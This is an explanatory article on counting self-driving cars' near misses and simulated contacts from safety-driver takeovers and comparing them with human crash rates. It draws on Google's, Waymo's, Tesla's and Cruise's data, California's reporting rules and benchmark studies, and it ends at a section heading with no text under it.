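# Would-have-been accidents as evidence of self-driving car safety: comparing near misses with human crash rates

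## What counts as a would-have-been accident

A would-have-been accident is a crash that a self-driving car avoided only because a person took over the controls. The term applies to supervised testing, in which a developer runs its cars on public roads with a trained safety driver, who watches the road and the automated system and takes the wheel when something looks wrong. Engineers later work out whether the car would have touched something, or been struck, if the safety driver had not taken over. Developers and commentators have divided the miles driven by the number of such events and compared the result with how often people crash, to judge how close a car is to not needing a safety driver.

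Would-have-been accidents need counting because a test car's real crash record understates how often the car would crash without its safety driver, who is there to prevent the crashes it is about to cause. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo in 2016, shows how large the difference can be. *In California tests, self-driving cars still need human help* (Pritchard, 2016) reports that Google's cars had nine collisions between September 2014 and January 2016, and that researchers at Virginia Tech held the other car responsible every time. (*Humans Saved Google's Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents* (Korosec, 2016) gives 17 collisions, probably over a longer stretch of testing, and again none was Google's fault.) By Google's own analysis, safety drivers prevented 13 more contacts in roughly the same period, ten of which the car's behaviour would have caused.

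### Google's report for 2014 and 2015

The count of 13 comes from a report that Google filed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for test cars in the state. The report covers September 2014 to November 2015, when Google's cars drove 424,331 miles in automated mode on California's public roads.

The widest category in such a report is the disengagement, any switch from automated to manual control, whether the person or the system starts it. Google's cars had many thousands of these a year, nearly all routine. Brad Templeton, a consultant who had earlier worked on Google's car, listed the usual reasons in Robohub's *Google’s detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016): safety drivers take breaks, swap places, return to base, or turn onto a road that the car does not handle. Google published no total for these routine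 disengagements and reported only the 341 that it interpreted the state's rule as covering.

In 272 of the 341 disengagements, the system detected a fault in its own hardware or software and handed control back. The car showed a red light and sounded a chime, and the safety driver took over in an average of 0.84 seconds, as Korosec reported. The faults included 39 hardware problems and 80 "software discrepancies". The most common was a "perception discrepancy". Google did not explain the term, but Templeton took it to mean strange sensor data or a serious disagreement between sensors.

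In the other 69, the safety driver took over because safe operation required it. These were interventions, meaning disengagements in which the safety driver acts on a perceived risk. Developers tell safety drivers to take the wheel at any doubt, including doubt about what other people on the road are doing. In Templeton's example, a safety driver takes over when a group of schoolchildren crosses against the light, rather than waiting to see how the car copes. Google's safety drivers therefore made more interventions than the 69, which are those the company judged significant for safety when it reviewed its takeovers afterwards.

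Engineers then ran each event through a replay simulation, a computer reconstruction in which the automated system stays in control. In 13 of the 69 replays the car hit something, and Google called these events simulated contacts, a term that covers any touch, however slight. The car's behaviour caused ten of the contacts, including two with traffic cones, and reckless moves by other drivers caused the other three. News accounts from that week disagree about the total mostly because of the cones. Pritchard left them out and wrote of 11 avoided crashes, eight of them the car's fault. Chris Urmson, who led the project, told Pritchard that the safety driver had not averted a big wreck in any of these events.

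Google claimed that none of the remaining 56 interventions would have ended in contact. It still classed them as significant for safety because the replay showed behaviour that could cause a contact elsewhere, such as misreading a traffic light, failing to yield to a pedestrian or cyclist, or breaking a traffic law. It isn't obvious that such events should count as zero, because a car that often runs red lights at empty junctions will eventually run one when someone is in the way.

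Some of the 56 were probably near misses. A near miss is an event that came close to a crash, whether or not a crash would have followed without a takeover. The red light at the empty junction is not one, since there was nothing nearby to hit. Many near misses involve no intervention, as when the car brakes on its own at the last moment. A list of interventions is therefore not a list of near misses, although writers on the subject often treat it as one.

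Dividing Google's miles by its counts gives these averages for the whole period:

| Events in Google's report | Number | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable disengagements | 341 | 1,240 |
| Faults that the system detected | 272 | 1,560 |
| Interventions needed for safety | 69 | 6,150 |
| Simulated contacts | 13 | 32,600 |
| Simulated contacts that the car's behaviour caused | 10 | 42,400 |

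The rate of simulated contacts fell steeply between 2014 and 2015. Eight of the 13 contacts occurred in the roughly 53,400 miles that the cars drove in 2014, or one per 6,700 miles. The other five occurred in the roughly 370,900 miles driven in 2015, or one per 74,000. Google also pointed to a run of 230,000 miles between April and November 2015 with no simulated contacts. Templeton called that figure cherry-picked, and he was right, since all five of that year's contacts occurred in the remaining 141,000 miles or so, a rate of one per 28,000. The same report thus supports a rate of one per 6,700 miles, one per 28,000, one per 74,000, or none in 230,000, depending on the period chosen. Urmson did not expect steady improvement, and warned that the number might rise again as the cars encountered denser streets, worse weather and other times of day.

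Templeton noted that 29 of the 69 interventions came in the last five months, and he read this as a rising rate. Per mile, the rise is small. If Google spread its 2015 driving evenly over the months, its safety drivers intervened about once per 5,800 miles in those five months and once per 6,400 miles before that. But the five months fall within the run without simulated contacts, so apparently none of the 29 would have ended in contact. Simulated contacts thus show a great deal of progress in 2015 that interventions do not, and whether that progress was real depends on how far one trusts Google's replays.

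### California's reporting rule

Google had lobbied against having to report disengagements, arguing that people could misinterpret the data. The requirement came from a 2014 state rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations. A company had to report a disengagement when a failure of the automated technology was detected, or when the safe operation of the vehicle required the safety driver to disengage and "take immediate manual control". (For test cars with nobody at the wheel, the second condition was that the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required someone to deactivate the system.) Google reported 272 disengagements of the first kind and 69 of the second.

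Each January, companies had to submit a summary of the year to the end of November. It gave the miles each car had driven each month and, for every disengagement, the type of road, the party that initiated the switch, and a plain-language description of the cause. The rule did not require companies to find out whether a crash would have followed. Most of what the public knew about would-have-been accidents in 2016 came from Google's voluntary disclosure of its 13 simulated contacts.

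A takeover counts as a safety takeover only if safety "required" it, and each company decided for itself what "required" meant. A safety driver may take over at a hint of trouble and then learn from the replay that the car had the situation under control. One company could reasonably exclude that event because safety did not require the takeover, while another could just as reasonably include it because the driver could not have known that at the time.

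In their first reports, companies interpreted the reporting rule very differently. Nissan listed 106 disengagements in 1,485 miles, or one per 14 miles. Delphi, a parts supplier that tested mainly on highways, listed 405 in 16,600 miles, but its own breakdown suggested that only a few were system problems. Volkswagen listed 85 in about 5,500 miles. Tesla listed none, and Templeton presumed this was because it did not regard its cars as having a fully autonomous mode. Templeton (2017) found in *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports* that, a year later, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise filed mostly "planned" disengagements, which the rule did not cover, and left out the unplanned ones it was supposed to report.

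The wording of the causes varied as much as the counts. Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020), a law firm's commentary on the reports for 2019, notes that several companies wrote "perception discrepancy" where the supplier Valeo wrote "false detection of object". Toyota's research institute described nearly all of its events as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", which could cover almost any cause. The commentary is sympathetic to the industry, but its point about incentives is fair. A company can get a low count by driving on easy roads, while a company that tests new, buggy software in a difficult city will look worse even though its test was more useful.

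*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the DMV's announcement of the reports for December 2024 to November 2025, repeats that they are meant to give insight into each permit holder's operations and are not designed for comparing companies. The reports exclude testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation, as well as any service that runs under a deployment permit and any system that still needs constant human supervision by design. The last exclusion is relevant to Tesla, which recorded no California test miles for the sixth year in a row, according to Goytia (2026), in *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. Most of the reported driving is still supervised, or was until recently. In the year to November 2024, companies drove 3.9 million of the 4.5 million test miles with a safety driver aboard, according to the California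 DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

The disengagement reports for 2025 are probably the last. The California DMV put new rules out for comment in April 2025, revised the text in December and again in January, and announced their approval on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Order to Adopt* replaces disengagement reporting with a monthly report, from each company that tests with safety drivers, of every case in which a driver took over in response to a "system failure". The order defines this as a malfunction, in the automated system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The company must give the time, coordinates and cause of each failure. It must report them all "irrespective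 of the results of simulations", so it can't leave out a failure because a simulated replay came out well.

This duty starts 120 days after the rules take effect. Counted from the day of approval, that was 26 August 2026, but a later effective date would delay it. On the same timetable, companies must submit monthly reports of their test miles and of every instance of hard braking by the automated system on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The hard-braking reports are the closest the new rules come to a count of near misses, because they include close calls that the car resolved without help. They will also include cases where the car braked hard for no reason, which is presumably why companies must state what object, if any, the system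 registered. Companies must still report crashes, in the format that federal regulators use.

The industry had opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the California DMV agreed that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", in part because they included "precautionary or routine interventions". Some companies may have reported such interventions, but the old rule, on its face, covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety.

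The change matters for anyone who hopes to count would-have-been accidents from public data. Events like Google's 272 detected faults clearly fall under the new duty, but events like the 69 safety interventions, the source of all 13 simulated contacts, may or may not. If software running exactly as its engineers wrote it misjudges a gap in traffic, a company could well report the event, because the DMV's definition extends to "degraded" performance and the list of causes that companies choose from includes the actions of other road users. The company could also argue that nothing malfunctioned. Companies interpreted the word California replaced in different ways, and they may do the same with the new one. Neither version of the rule requires anyone to report simulated contacts. Templeton wanted that requirement in 2017, though he conceded that it takes a good simulator, which the law can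 hardly demand of every company.

### The argument in premises

Templeton compared Google's cars with human drivers within days of the company's filing. The cars had one simulated contact per 74,000 miles, and he roughly guessed that people touch something about once per 100,000 miles. He concluded that the cars were close to the human level, though only on California's snowless roads. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, was more cautious. He told Pritchard that Google's rate was "not terribly high, but certainly not trivial", and that a comparison is difficult because even the best data on human drivers miss minor collisions.

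Templeton hedged his version, and Google did not claim that its cars were ready. But the reasoning has a stronger form, in which a low enough count settles the matter, and that form needs five things to be true at once:

1. **The human rate covers the same kind of event in the same conditions.** If a brushed traffic cone counts against the car, then brushed traffic cones have to count against people as well, on similar roads and in similar weather.
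2. **Each counted event would have been a crash.** The replay has to be right about the car, and also about the other people on the road, who in reality saw the safety driver's manoeuvre and not the car's.
3. **The count misses no crash that the car would have had alone, and supervision adds none.** Google's 13 came entirely from the safety interventions. Its 272 detected faults enter the count as harmless, although in each of them a person was there to take the wheel. In the other direction, a safety driver who brakes abruptly can cause a collision that the car would have avoided.
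4. **There are enough events to estimate a rate.** Google had 13 in all and five in 2015.
5. **The system under test is the system that will carry passengers.** Google corrected its software after events like these and sent the corrections to the whole fleet, so the cars that produced the eight contacts of 2014 were not running the software of late 2015.

If all five hold, and if we accept that matching human drivers is good enough, a rate of would-have-been accidents at or below the human crash rate shows that the car is ready to drive without a safety driver.

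## Which human crash rate to compare with

Estimates of how often people crash differ by a factor of ten or more, depending on what counts as a crash. In his Robohub article of January 2016, Templeton gave three estimates for the United States. Drivers report about six million crashes a year to the police, or one per 500,000 miles. Insurers put the number at about twice that, or one per 250,000 miles. If every contact counts, including unreported kerb strikes and light touches in car parks, he thought the rate could be as bad as one per 100,000 miles. Templeton's *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety* (2020) uses similar figures, including perhaps 30 million unreported crashes a year, a number he called hard to pin down.

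Google's cars had one simulated contact per 74,000 miles in 2015. That rate is about a third higher than the human contact rate in Templeton's lowest category, 3.4 times the rate of human crashes known to insurers, and nearly seven times the rate in police records.

The rate of police-reported crashes is the wrong human rate to compare with a self-driving car's would-have-been accidents. A person who clips a traffic cone does not call the police, and in California a crash must cause at least $1,000 in damage to meet the state's reporting threshold. Dividing one rate by the other therefore counts the self-driving car's lightest contacts but not those of human drivers.

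A 2016 press comparison made this mistake by setting about 30 events per million miles for Google's cars against 1.9 for human drivers, which makes the cars look 16 times worse. The 30 fits Google's 13 simulated contacts in 424,331 miles. The 1.9 fits a federal rate of 1.92 police-reported crashes per million miles, which *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates Using Naturalistic Data* (Goodall, 2021) quotes in its review of early studies. The same review includes a human rate of 20.2 per million miles that counts minor crashes. Compared with that rate, the 13 contacts make Google's cars look about 1.5 times worse.

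Researchers have made this mistake too. Dixit and colleagues (2016) compared 21.2 real crashes per million miles for Google's test cars with 0.5 for Californian drivers. The human rate came from highway patrol records, which leave out local streets, where much of the testing took place. In *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021) compared Waymo's 15 and Cruise's 67 crashes per million test miles with a national rate of 4.4. They warned that the test figures do not reflect the systems' true performance, because safety drivers were still intervening. Those interventions make the cars look better than they are, while the mismatch in what counts as a crash makes them look worse. The published rates don't show which effect is larger.

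### Crashes missing from police records

Police data miss crashes because some drivers never report them and some reports never reach a database. The latest estimates from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, are that drivers do not report about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of nonfatal injury crashes (Blincoe et al., 2023). To correct a police count, researchers divide it by the share of crashes that drivers do report, so each recorded damage-only crash counts as about 2.5 crashes.

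Naturalistic driving studies, which put cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars, suggest that the gap is wider. Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, used the largest American study of this kind, which recorded about 3,500 drivers over some 34 million miles between 2012 and 2014. They counted police-reportable crashes, which they defined as those serious enough that a driver would normally report them, with a threshold of roughly $1,500 of damage or an impact of comparable force. The drivers had 5.8 such crashes per million miles and reported 0.9 of them, so about 84% went unreported. On that estimate, there are 6.25 actual damage-only crashes for each one on record. Counting minor crashes as well, the drivers had 20.2 per million miles, or one per 50,000 miles, which is twice as often as Templeton's guess.

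The rate of 20.2 is weighted by age because drivers under 25 made up 37% of the participants but only 12% of licensed drivers, and the study also recruited many older people. Without this weighting, the rate is 26.8.

Google commissioned a study from Virginia Tech's transportation institute. The study's introduction calls the usual comparison "apples to oranges" because California had a full record of test-car crashes but an incomplete record of other crashes. Virginia Tech's *National crash rate for conventional vehicles higher than crash rate of self-driving cars* (2016) announced that, with matched definitions, Google's cars had 3.2 police-reportable crashes per million miles against an estimated 4.2 for the nation, and 8.8 crashes of any kind against 20.2. The cars still had safety drivers aboard, but the human crash data are much better than any Templeton had.

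Neither correction for unreported crashes is solid. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis Using Police-Reported Crash Data* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) applied both to the same police records and got 8.9 crashes per million miles with the NHTSA correction and 19.8 with the naturalistic one. The NHTSA estimate depends partly on a telephone survey that set no minimum for damage, and on data more than a decade old. For the naturalistic estimate, Blanco and colleagues judged damage from video and sensor traces and relied on participants to say whether they had told the police. None of their drivers came from the cities where self-driving fleets now operate.

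### Counting vehicles rather than crashes

Templeton's top rung has another error, which many researchers also make. Dividing the nation's crashes by the nation's miles gives crashes per mile, but a company that tracks its own fleet counts how often one of its cars is in a crash. The two rates differ because most crashes involve more than one vehicle.

Scanlon and colleagues explain this with a town of six cars that each drive 2,000 miles a year. Two of them collide, and a third runs off the road. The town has had two crashes in 12,000 miles, or one per 6,000. But three cars have crashed, so the average driver crashes once per 4,000 miles, which is the rate to compare with a fleet's record. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, an average of 1.78 vehicles per crash. Templeton's figure of one crash per 500,000 miles should therefore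 be closer to one per 300,000.

His lowest rung probably needs the same correction. Thirty million crashes with 1.78 vehicles each would mean about one contact every 56,000 miles, close to the naturalistic rate. The true rate would be somewhat lower, because a light contact is more likely to involve a single vehicle and a kerb or post.

Templeton's middle figure, one per 250,000 miles, has no exact modern equivalent. The closest is from a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, which estimated that human drivers in Waymo's service areas generated 3.26 third-party property damage claims per million miles, or one per 307,000 miles. These claims are made only when someone else seeks compensation, so they exclude scrapes against a driver's own garage. Templeton's figure is at least roughly the same size.

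The table compares Google's 2015 rate of 13.5 simulated contacts per million miles with each of these human rates. The rates from Scanlon and colleagues are based on crashes from 2022.

| Human rate | Events per million miles | Miles per event | Google's 2015 rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton: crashes reported to police | 2.0 | 500,000 | 6.7 |
| Templeton: crashes known to insurers | 4.0 | 250,000 | 3.4 |
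| Templeton: every contact | 10 | 100,000 | 1.3 |
| Scanlon and colleagues: vehicles in police-reported crashes, all roads | 3.3 | 304,000 | 4.1 |
| The same, passenger vehicles off the interstates | 4.1 | 244,000 | 3.3 |
| The same, with the NHTSA correction | 8.9 | 112,000 | 1.5 |
| The same, with the naturalistic correction | 19.8 | 51,000 | 0.7 |
| Blanco and colleagues: all crashes of filmed drivers | 20.2 | 50,000 | 0.7 |

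The last two rows, in which Google's cars do better than people, overstate the cars' safety because they leave out the cars' real crashes. The human rate for all crashes includes crashes in which someone else hits the driver. For Google's cars, most of those crashes are in the record of real crashes. A safety driver can keep the car from hitting something but can do little about a driver coming up behind, which is presumably why other people caused all of Google's real collisions in the period but only three of its 13 simulated contacts.

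A car without a safety driver would have had both the real crashes and the simulated contacts. Blanco and colleagues found 8.7 real crashes per million miles in Google's automated driving up to October 2015. If that rate held for 2015, the total for the year is about 22 per million miles, roughly level with filmed human drivers. For the whole reporting period, adding the 30.6 simulated contacts per million miles to the 21.2 real crashes that Dixit and colleagues counted gives 52, or 2.6 times the human rate. Templeton added the two kinds together in 2020, when Waymo published both for its cars around Phoenix.

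### Roads

A human benchmark is a crash rate for human drivers, calculated for comparison with an automated fleet, with stated roads, places, vehicles and crash threshold. It should fit the fleet's operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours the system is designed for. Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, built theirs from public records for 2022. They took crashes from federal and state databases and mileage from highway agencies, then removed freeways and heavy vehicles from both, as far as the data allowed. They divided the remaining number of crashed vehicles by the remaining miles.

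Excluding interstates raised the national rate of police-reported crashes by 19%. Excluding trucks, buses and motorcycles changed it by only about 4%. Most such adjustments raise the human rate and so favour Waymo, but they are reasonable because Waymo's driverless service then used only passenger cars on surface streets.

Road type affects the crash rate more for minor crashes than for severe ones. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) tabulates the filmed drivers' crashes by type of road. Counting all crashes, the drivers had 32 per million miles off the freeway and fewer than 10 on it. For crashes that were at least police-reportable, the rates were 7.8 off the freeway and 3.9 on it. For crashes that set off an airbag, they were nearly equal, at 0.26 off the freeway and 0.29 on it. City streets produce many light, low-speed contacts.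 Simulated contacts are usually of this kind, so matching the road type matters most for them.

Goodall used these data to adjust the crash rates that Tesla publishes for Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs constant human supervision. By Tesla's figures, its cars crashed 43% less often per mile with Autopilot than when people drove with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. But 93% of Autopilot's miles were on roads that Goodall classed as freeways, compared with 30% of the manual miles.

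He estimates what each rate would be on the national mix of roads, which is 28% freeway. Drivers have police-reportable crashes 2.01 times as often off the freeway as on it. If the freeway rate is *f*, a car on Autopilot's mix would crash at a rate of 0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f* = 1.07*f*. On the national mix it would crash at a rate of 0.28*f* + 0.72 × 2.01*f* = 1.73*f*, so Autopilot's published rate rises by about 61%. The manual rate hardly changes, because those miles were already close to the national mix. Autopilot's 43% advantage shrinks to about 10%.

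This assumes that Autopilot's crash rate would double off the freeway as a human driver's does, which nobody had tested. Goodall could not compare Tesla's drivers with the general public because Tesla did not define a crash clearly enough. He estimated that adjusting for the age of Tesla's owners would raise the company's crash rates by another 11%.

A company that supplies its own benchmark can also change it. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) describes how Tesla replaced its past figures in January 2023 and merged two categories of manual driving, with and without active safety features, into one. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla had originally reported 49 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 102 without them. The merged rate was also 102, as would be expected if almost nobody had driven with the features on, even though emergency braking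 switches itself on at the start of every drive. Autopilot's rate for that quarter was 51% lower than the original rate with safety features and, after small corrections to Autopilot's own rate, 79% lower than the merged rate. That quarter is the extreme case, but the merged rate was higher than both original rates in eight of the 11 quarters that Goodall could check. Goodall suggests several explanations, but the public data can't confirm any of them.

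### Cities and ride-hail drivers

Crash rates differ more between cities than between road types. With the NHTSA correction, Scanlon and colleagues estimated that 5.8 vehicles per million miles were in injury crashes on San Francisco's surface streets, more than three times the national rate of 1.8. The rate was 2.3 in Los Angeles County and almost exactly average in Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix. Maricopa's rate doesn't support Templeton's 2020 suggestion that people might crash only half or a third as often in the calm suburbs where Waymo tested, though the suburb of Chandler may well be safer than the county as a whole.

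Local figures for light crashes are less reliable. California's database includes every reported injury crash, but some police agencies send it only some of their damage-only reports, or none. Only a third of San Francisco's recorded crashes were damage-only, compared with 71% nationally, so the database is probably missing many of the city's damage-only crashes.

Cruise, which tested in San Francisco, used a different human benchmark. Researchers from the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech had monitored ride-hail drivers in the city in two studies, one with 1,149 leased cars and the other with 89. Flannagan and colleagues (2023) combined the results and estimated one crash per 15,414 miles, or 65 per million, which is three times the highest rate in the table above. Cruise announced that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than this benchmark over their first million driverless miles.

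Chen and Shladover (2024) doubted the benchmark in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*. By their tally, the larger study alone gives 36 crashes per million miles and the smaller one 50, so the combined estimate is higher than either. This could be right, because each method of detection misses some crashes that the other would catch. But if a crash's records in the two datasets did not match exactly, the Michigan team may have counted it twice. Chen and Shladover also objected that the team had a high-confidence rate for a small part of the city but used a higher rate for the whole city.

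Uber reported 2,158 crashes in 139 million miles of trips in San Francisco in 2020, or 15.5 per million miles. The other estimate for ride-hail drivers in the city is 65 per million miles. If Cruise's cars crashed 65% less often than that, they crashed about 23 times per million miles, nearly 50% more often than Uber's drivers. The Uber figure is probably too low, since drivers may not report every minor crash to the company, and 2020 was a pandemic year with unusual traffic. Still, the two estimates differ by a factor of four, so the choice between them determines whether Cruise's cars appear much safer or less safe than ride-hail drivers. Neither estimate represents San Francisco drivers in general, since ride-hail drivers are younger, more often male, and work longer hours.

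### Who hit whom

Some counts, including Google's figure of ten, leave out contacts that other people caused. A matching human rate would have to leave out such crashes too. Uber held its own driver mainly responsible in 23% of its San Francisco crashes and the other party in 55%, with the rest undetermined. If those shares held for all contacts, the human rate of 20.2 per million miles would fall to between 5 and 9, compared with 24 per million for Google's ten contacts. The shares are Uber's own judgement and cover only reported crashes, so I would not rely on the exact ratio. But excluding crashes caused by others from the car's rate and not from the human rate gives the car a large and unfair advantage.

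A self-driving car may contribute to a rear-end crash even though the driver behind is almost always legally at fault. Goodall (2021) found that other drivers rear-ended automated test cars in California 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for the filmed human drivers. Location explains part of the difference, since the human rate rises to 7.6 in business and industrial districts. The rate was 10.4 for Waymo's cars in Mountain View and 43.6 for Cruise's in downtown San Francisco. Other drivers hit the test cars more often when the cars were stopped than when they were moving, so Goodall suspects the cause is where and when the test cars stop at junctions rather than sudden braking. Cars that stop where other drivers do not expect it may be hit more often.

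*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang 2026), a preprint dated November, is the most recent attempt to compare automated and human driving on the same basis. It compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it needs no mileage data and can cover every company that reports crashes to NHTSA. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' written accounts into the categories of the federal sample of police reports. Of the 828 automated-vehicle crashes between 2021 and 2024, only 12% to 36% would count as police-reportable, depending on the definition. A company's full list of crashes is therefore about three to eight times as long as the part that can be compared with a police-reported crash rate.

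Under every definition Jang used, single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times the human share), as did crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path (0.23 to 0.46 times). In the more serious rear-end collisions, the automated car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit from behind, whereas the two counts are equal for human drivers. The language model placed only 74% of crashes in the right category, but the single-vehicle result and the rear-end ratio still hold when checked against the coded fields in the reports. The result for turning crashes is harder to check.

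Other differences disappeared. For example, backing crashes looked ten times as common among automated cars until Jang stopped counting a crash as serious just because the automated car was towed. Companies tow a car that cannot resume automated driving even if it is barely damaged. Scanlon and colleagues advise against tow-away benchmarks for the same reason.

Scanlon and colleagues recommend comparing more severe outcomes, such as airbag deployments, serious injuries and deaths, because people report nearly all of them and they can be defined the same way for human drivers and self-driving cars. This advice is sound for a large driverless fleet but nearly useless for would-have-been accidents. Google's 13 simulated contacts included no severe crashes, so they can only be compared with a human rate for light contacts, which is the rate Scanlon and colleagues trust least.

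### The average driver or an attentive one

All these human rates are averages over everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or reading a message. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety announced in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars have 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, and its president noted that the human drivers in the comparison "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". A sober driver who watches the road should crash less often than the average, so a car that only matches the average is less safe than many human drivers.

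The argument for using the average human crash rate is that it shows how automated cars would change the total number of crashes. If they replace a cross-section of today's driving and crash less often than that driving did, fewer people get hurt. Templeton makes this argument, pointing out that states license teenagers after a half-hour test although everyone knows they are riskier than adults, and that about 40,000 people die on American roads each year. He estimates that if Waymo eventually carries a tenth of the country's trips, each month of delay would lead to more than 250 additional deaths. His estimate assumes that a month's delay now would also delay full-scale service by a month, and that the rides would replace average driving. A robotaxi that replaces a sober professional driver has to be safer than that driver to reduce crashes, but it could be much less safe than that and still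 reduce crashes if it replaces a drunk driver.

One argument for comparing self-driving cars with an attentive driver is that people are entitled to expect attentive driving. The law does not excuse a driver for hitting a pedestrian on the grounds that the average driving record includes drunk drivers. Philip Koopman, who works on automated vehicle safety, and his colleagues propose that liability rules require an automated car to do what an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have done in the same situation. Surveys cited in Goodall (2023) suggest that customers may want an even higher standard, with cars crashing four or five times less often than people. Scanlon and colleagues grant that an idealised driver may be closer to what society expects, but add that comparing cars with one cannot show how a new technology changes the existing number of crashes. I think both points are right,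 and that whether a car meets society's expectations is a separate question from how it changes the number of crashes.

Waymo has a simulated model of such a driver, called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". The simulated driver is sober and already watching the hazard as it develops, but needs a realistic human time to react before braking or steering. Engineers reconstruct a dangerous situation, put the model in the car's place, and compare whether it and the automated system each avoid the collision and, if not, how hard they hit. Waymo has done this with reconstructions of fatal crashes. The simulation does not give a crash rate per mile. For that, Goodall has elsewhere proposed adjusting the human benchmark to a "model driver" who is always sober, rested, attentive and cautious.

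In all 13 of Google's simulated contacts, an attentive safety driver had avoided the contact that the car made in the replay. Templeton concluded from Waymo's later data that the software was not yet as good as the company's safety drivers. He did not think it had to be for a first service, since Waymo trained the drivers in accident avoidance and their only job was to watch for trouble.

But a score of 13 to 0 overstates the human advantage. A simulated contact is counted only if a person took over in time, so the count cannot include events that the person would have handled worse than the car. For example, if the car braked for a cyclist the safety driver had not noticed, the driver did not intervene, so the event was never simulated. A fairer comparison between the car and an attentive person would run a model such as NIEON through a sample of ordinary test driving, not only through the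 interventions.

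## Deciding whether an intervention prevented a crash

After a successful intervention, no one can observe whether the car would have crashed without it, so a count of would-have-been accidents is only as reliable as the simulations used to replay the events. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo runs these replays and lists every real and simulated contact from a large part of its driving around Phoenix. All five authors worked for Waymo.

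### How Waymo replays a takeover

The replay starts just before the takeover. Engineers give the driving software the car's recorded position, orientation, speed and acceleration, along with the recorded sensor data, and let it drive on for a few seconds. They use the software version that was in the car at the time. A newer version would probably do better, but the result would be misleading because Waymo had used these same events to improve that version.

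The engineers then compare the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone nearby. If the car never occupies the same space as anyone else, they count the event as no contact. An overlap may mean a collision, or it may mean that someone's recorded path made sense only because the safety driver took over.

Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk with another vehicle behind it. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't trying to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the driver behind never has to brake. In the replay, the automated system keeps slowing the car, and the vehicle behind follows its recorded path and hits it. A real driver would probably have noticed the car slowing and braked.

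When paths overlap, Waymo runs a second simulation. It replaces the other person's recorded path after the takeover with a model of how people avoid collisions. In the crosswalk example, the modelled driver responds to the car ahead slowing by braking or swerving, after a reaction time and within human limits. Waymo calibrated these models on real collisions and near misses from naturalistic driving data. It uses different models for trucks, pedestrians and cyclists, and for different triggers, such as a car braking ahead or someone emerging from behind an obstruction. If the paths still overlap, Waymo records a simulated contact and grades its severity based on what the car hit, how fast and at what angle.

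This procedure has a bias that the description does not mention. Waymo applies the human models only to events where the paths overlap, so the models can only reduce the number of contacts. Suppose a cyclist stops after seeing a test car swerve as the safety driver takes over. In the replay, the car doesn't swerve and passes the stationary cyclist. The event counts as harmless because the paths do not overlap, but without the swerve the cyclist might have kept going and been hit.

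### The contacts around Phoenix

Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour. They also drove 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. The cars had 20 real contacts, and another 27 disengagements ended in contact when Waymo simulated them without the safety driver's takeover. In two of the real contacts, the safety driver had taken over before the impact, and the simulated collision without the takeover was somewhat worse. Waymo counted those two as simulated, for a total of 18 real and 29 simulated contacts.

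| Severity | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| S0: no injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| S1: at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| S1 with an airbag deployed or expected to deploy in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| S2 and S3: more serious injuries | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The classes come from ISO 26262, an international safety standard for vehicle electronics. Waymo grades only the first impact and does not simulate what the vehicles might hit afterwards. It defends this choice with crash records for similar driving. In those records, a later impact is worse than the first in only about 1% of collisions between vehicles, and in 5% of fatal ones.

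The real and simulated contacts are of different kinds. Fourteen of the 18 real contacts were rear-end collisions in which someone drove into the Waymo car. Of the 29 simulated contacts, 14 involved vehicles turning or crossing paths, nine were sideswipes, and only two were rear-end collisions. Templeton noted in *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety* that 62% of the contacts happened only in simulation. That share is higher, at 13 of 17, among the contacts that matter most for safety, those with a meaningful chance of injury.

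The count of would-have-been accidents also depends on the replays that found no contact. Schwall and colleagues report no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements, so there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements. Most were presumably routine and easy to rule out. But if the replays missed a contact in just one disengagement in a thousand, the true count would be about twice the published one.

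### What the replay assumes about other people

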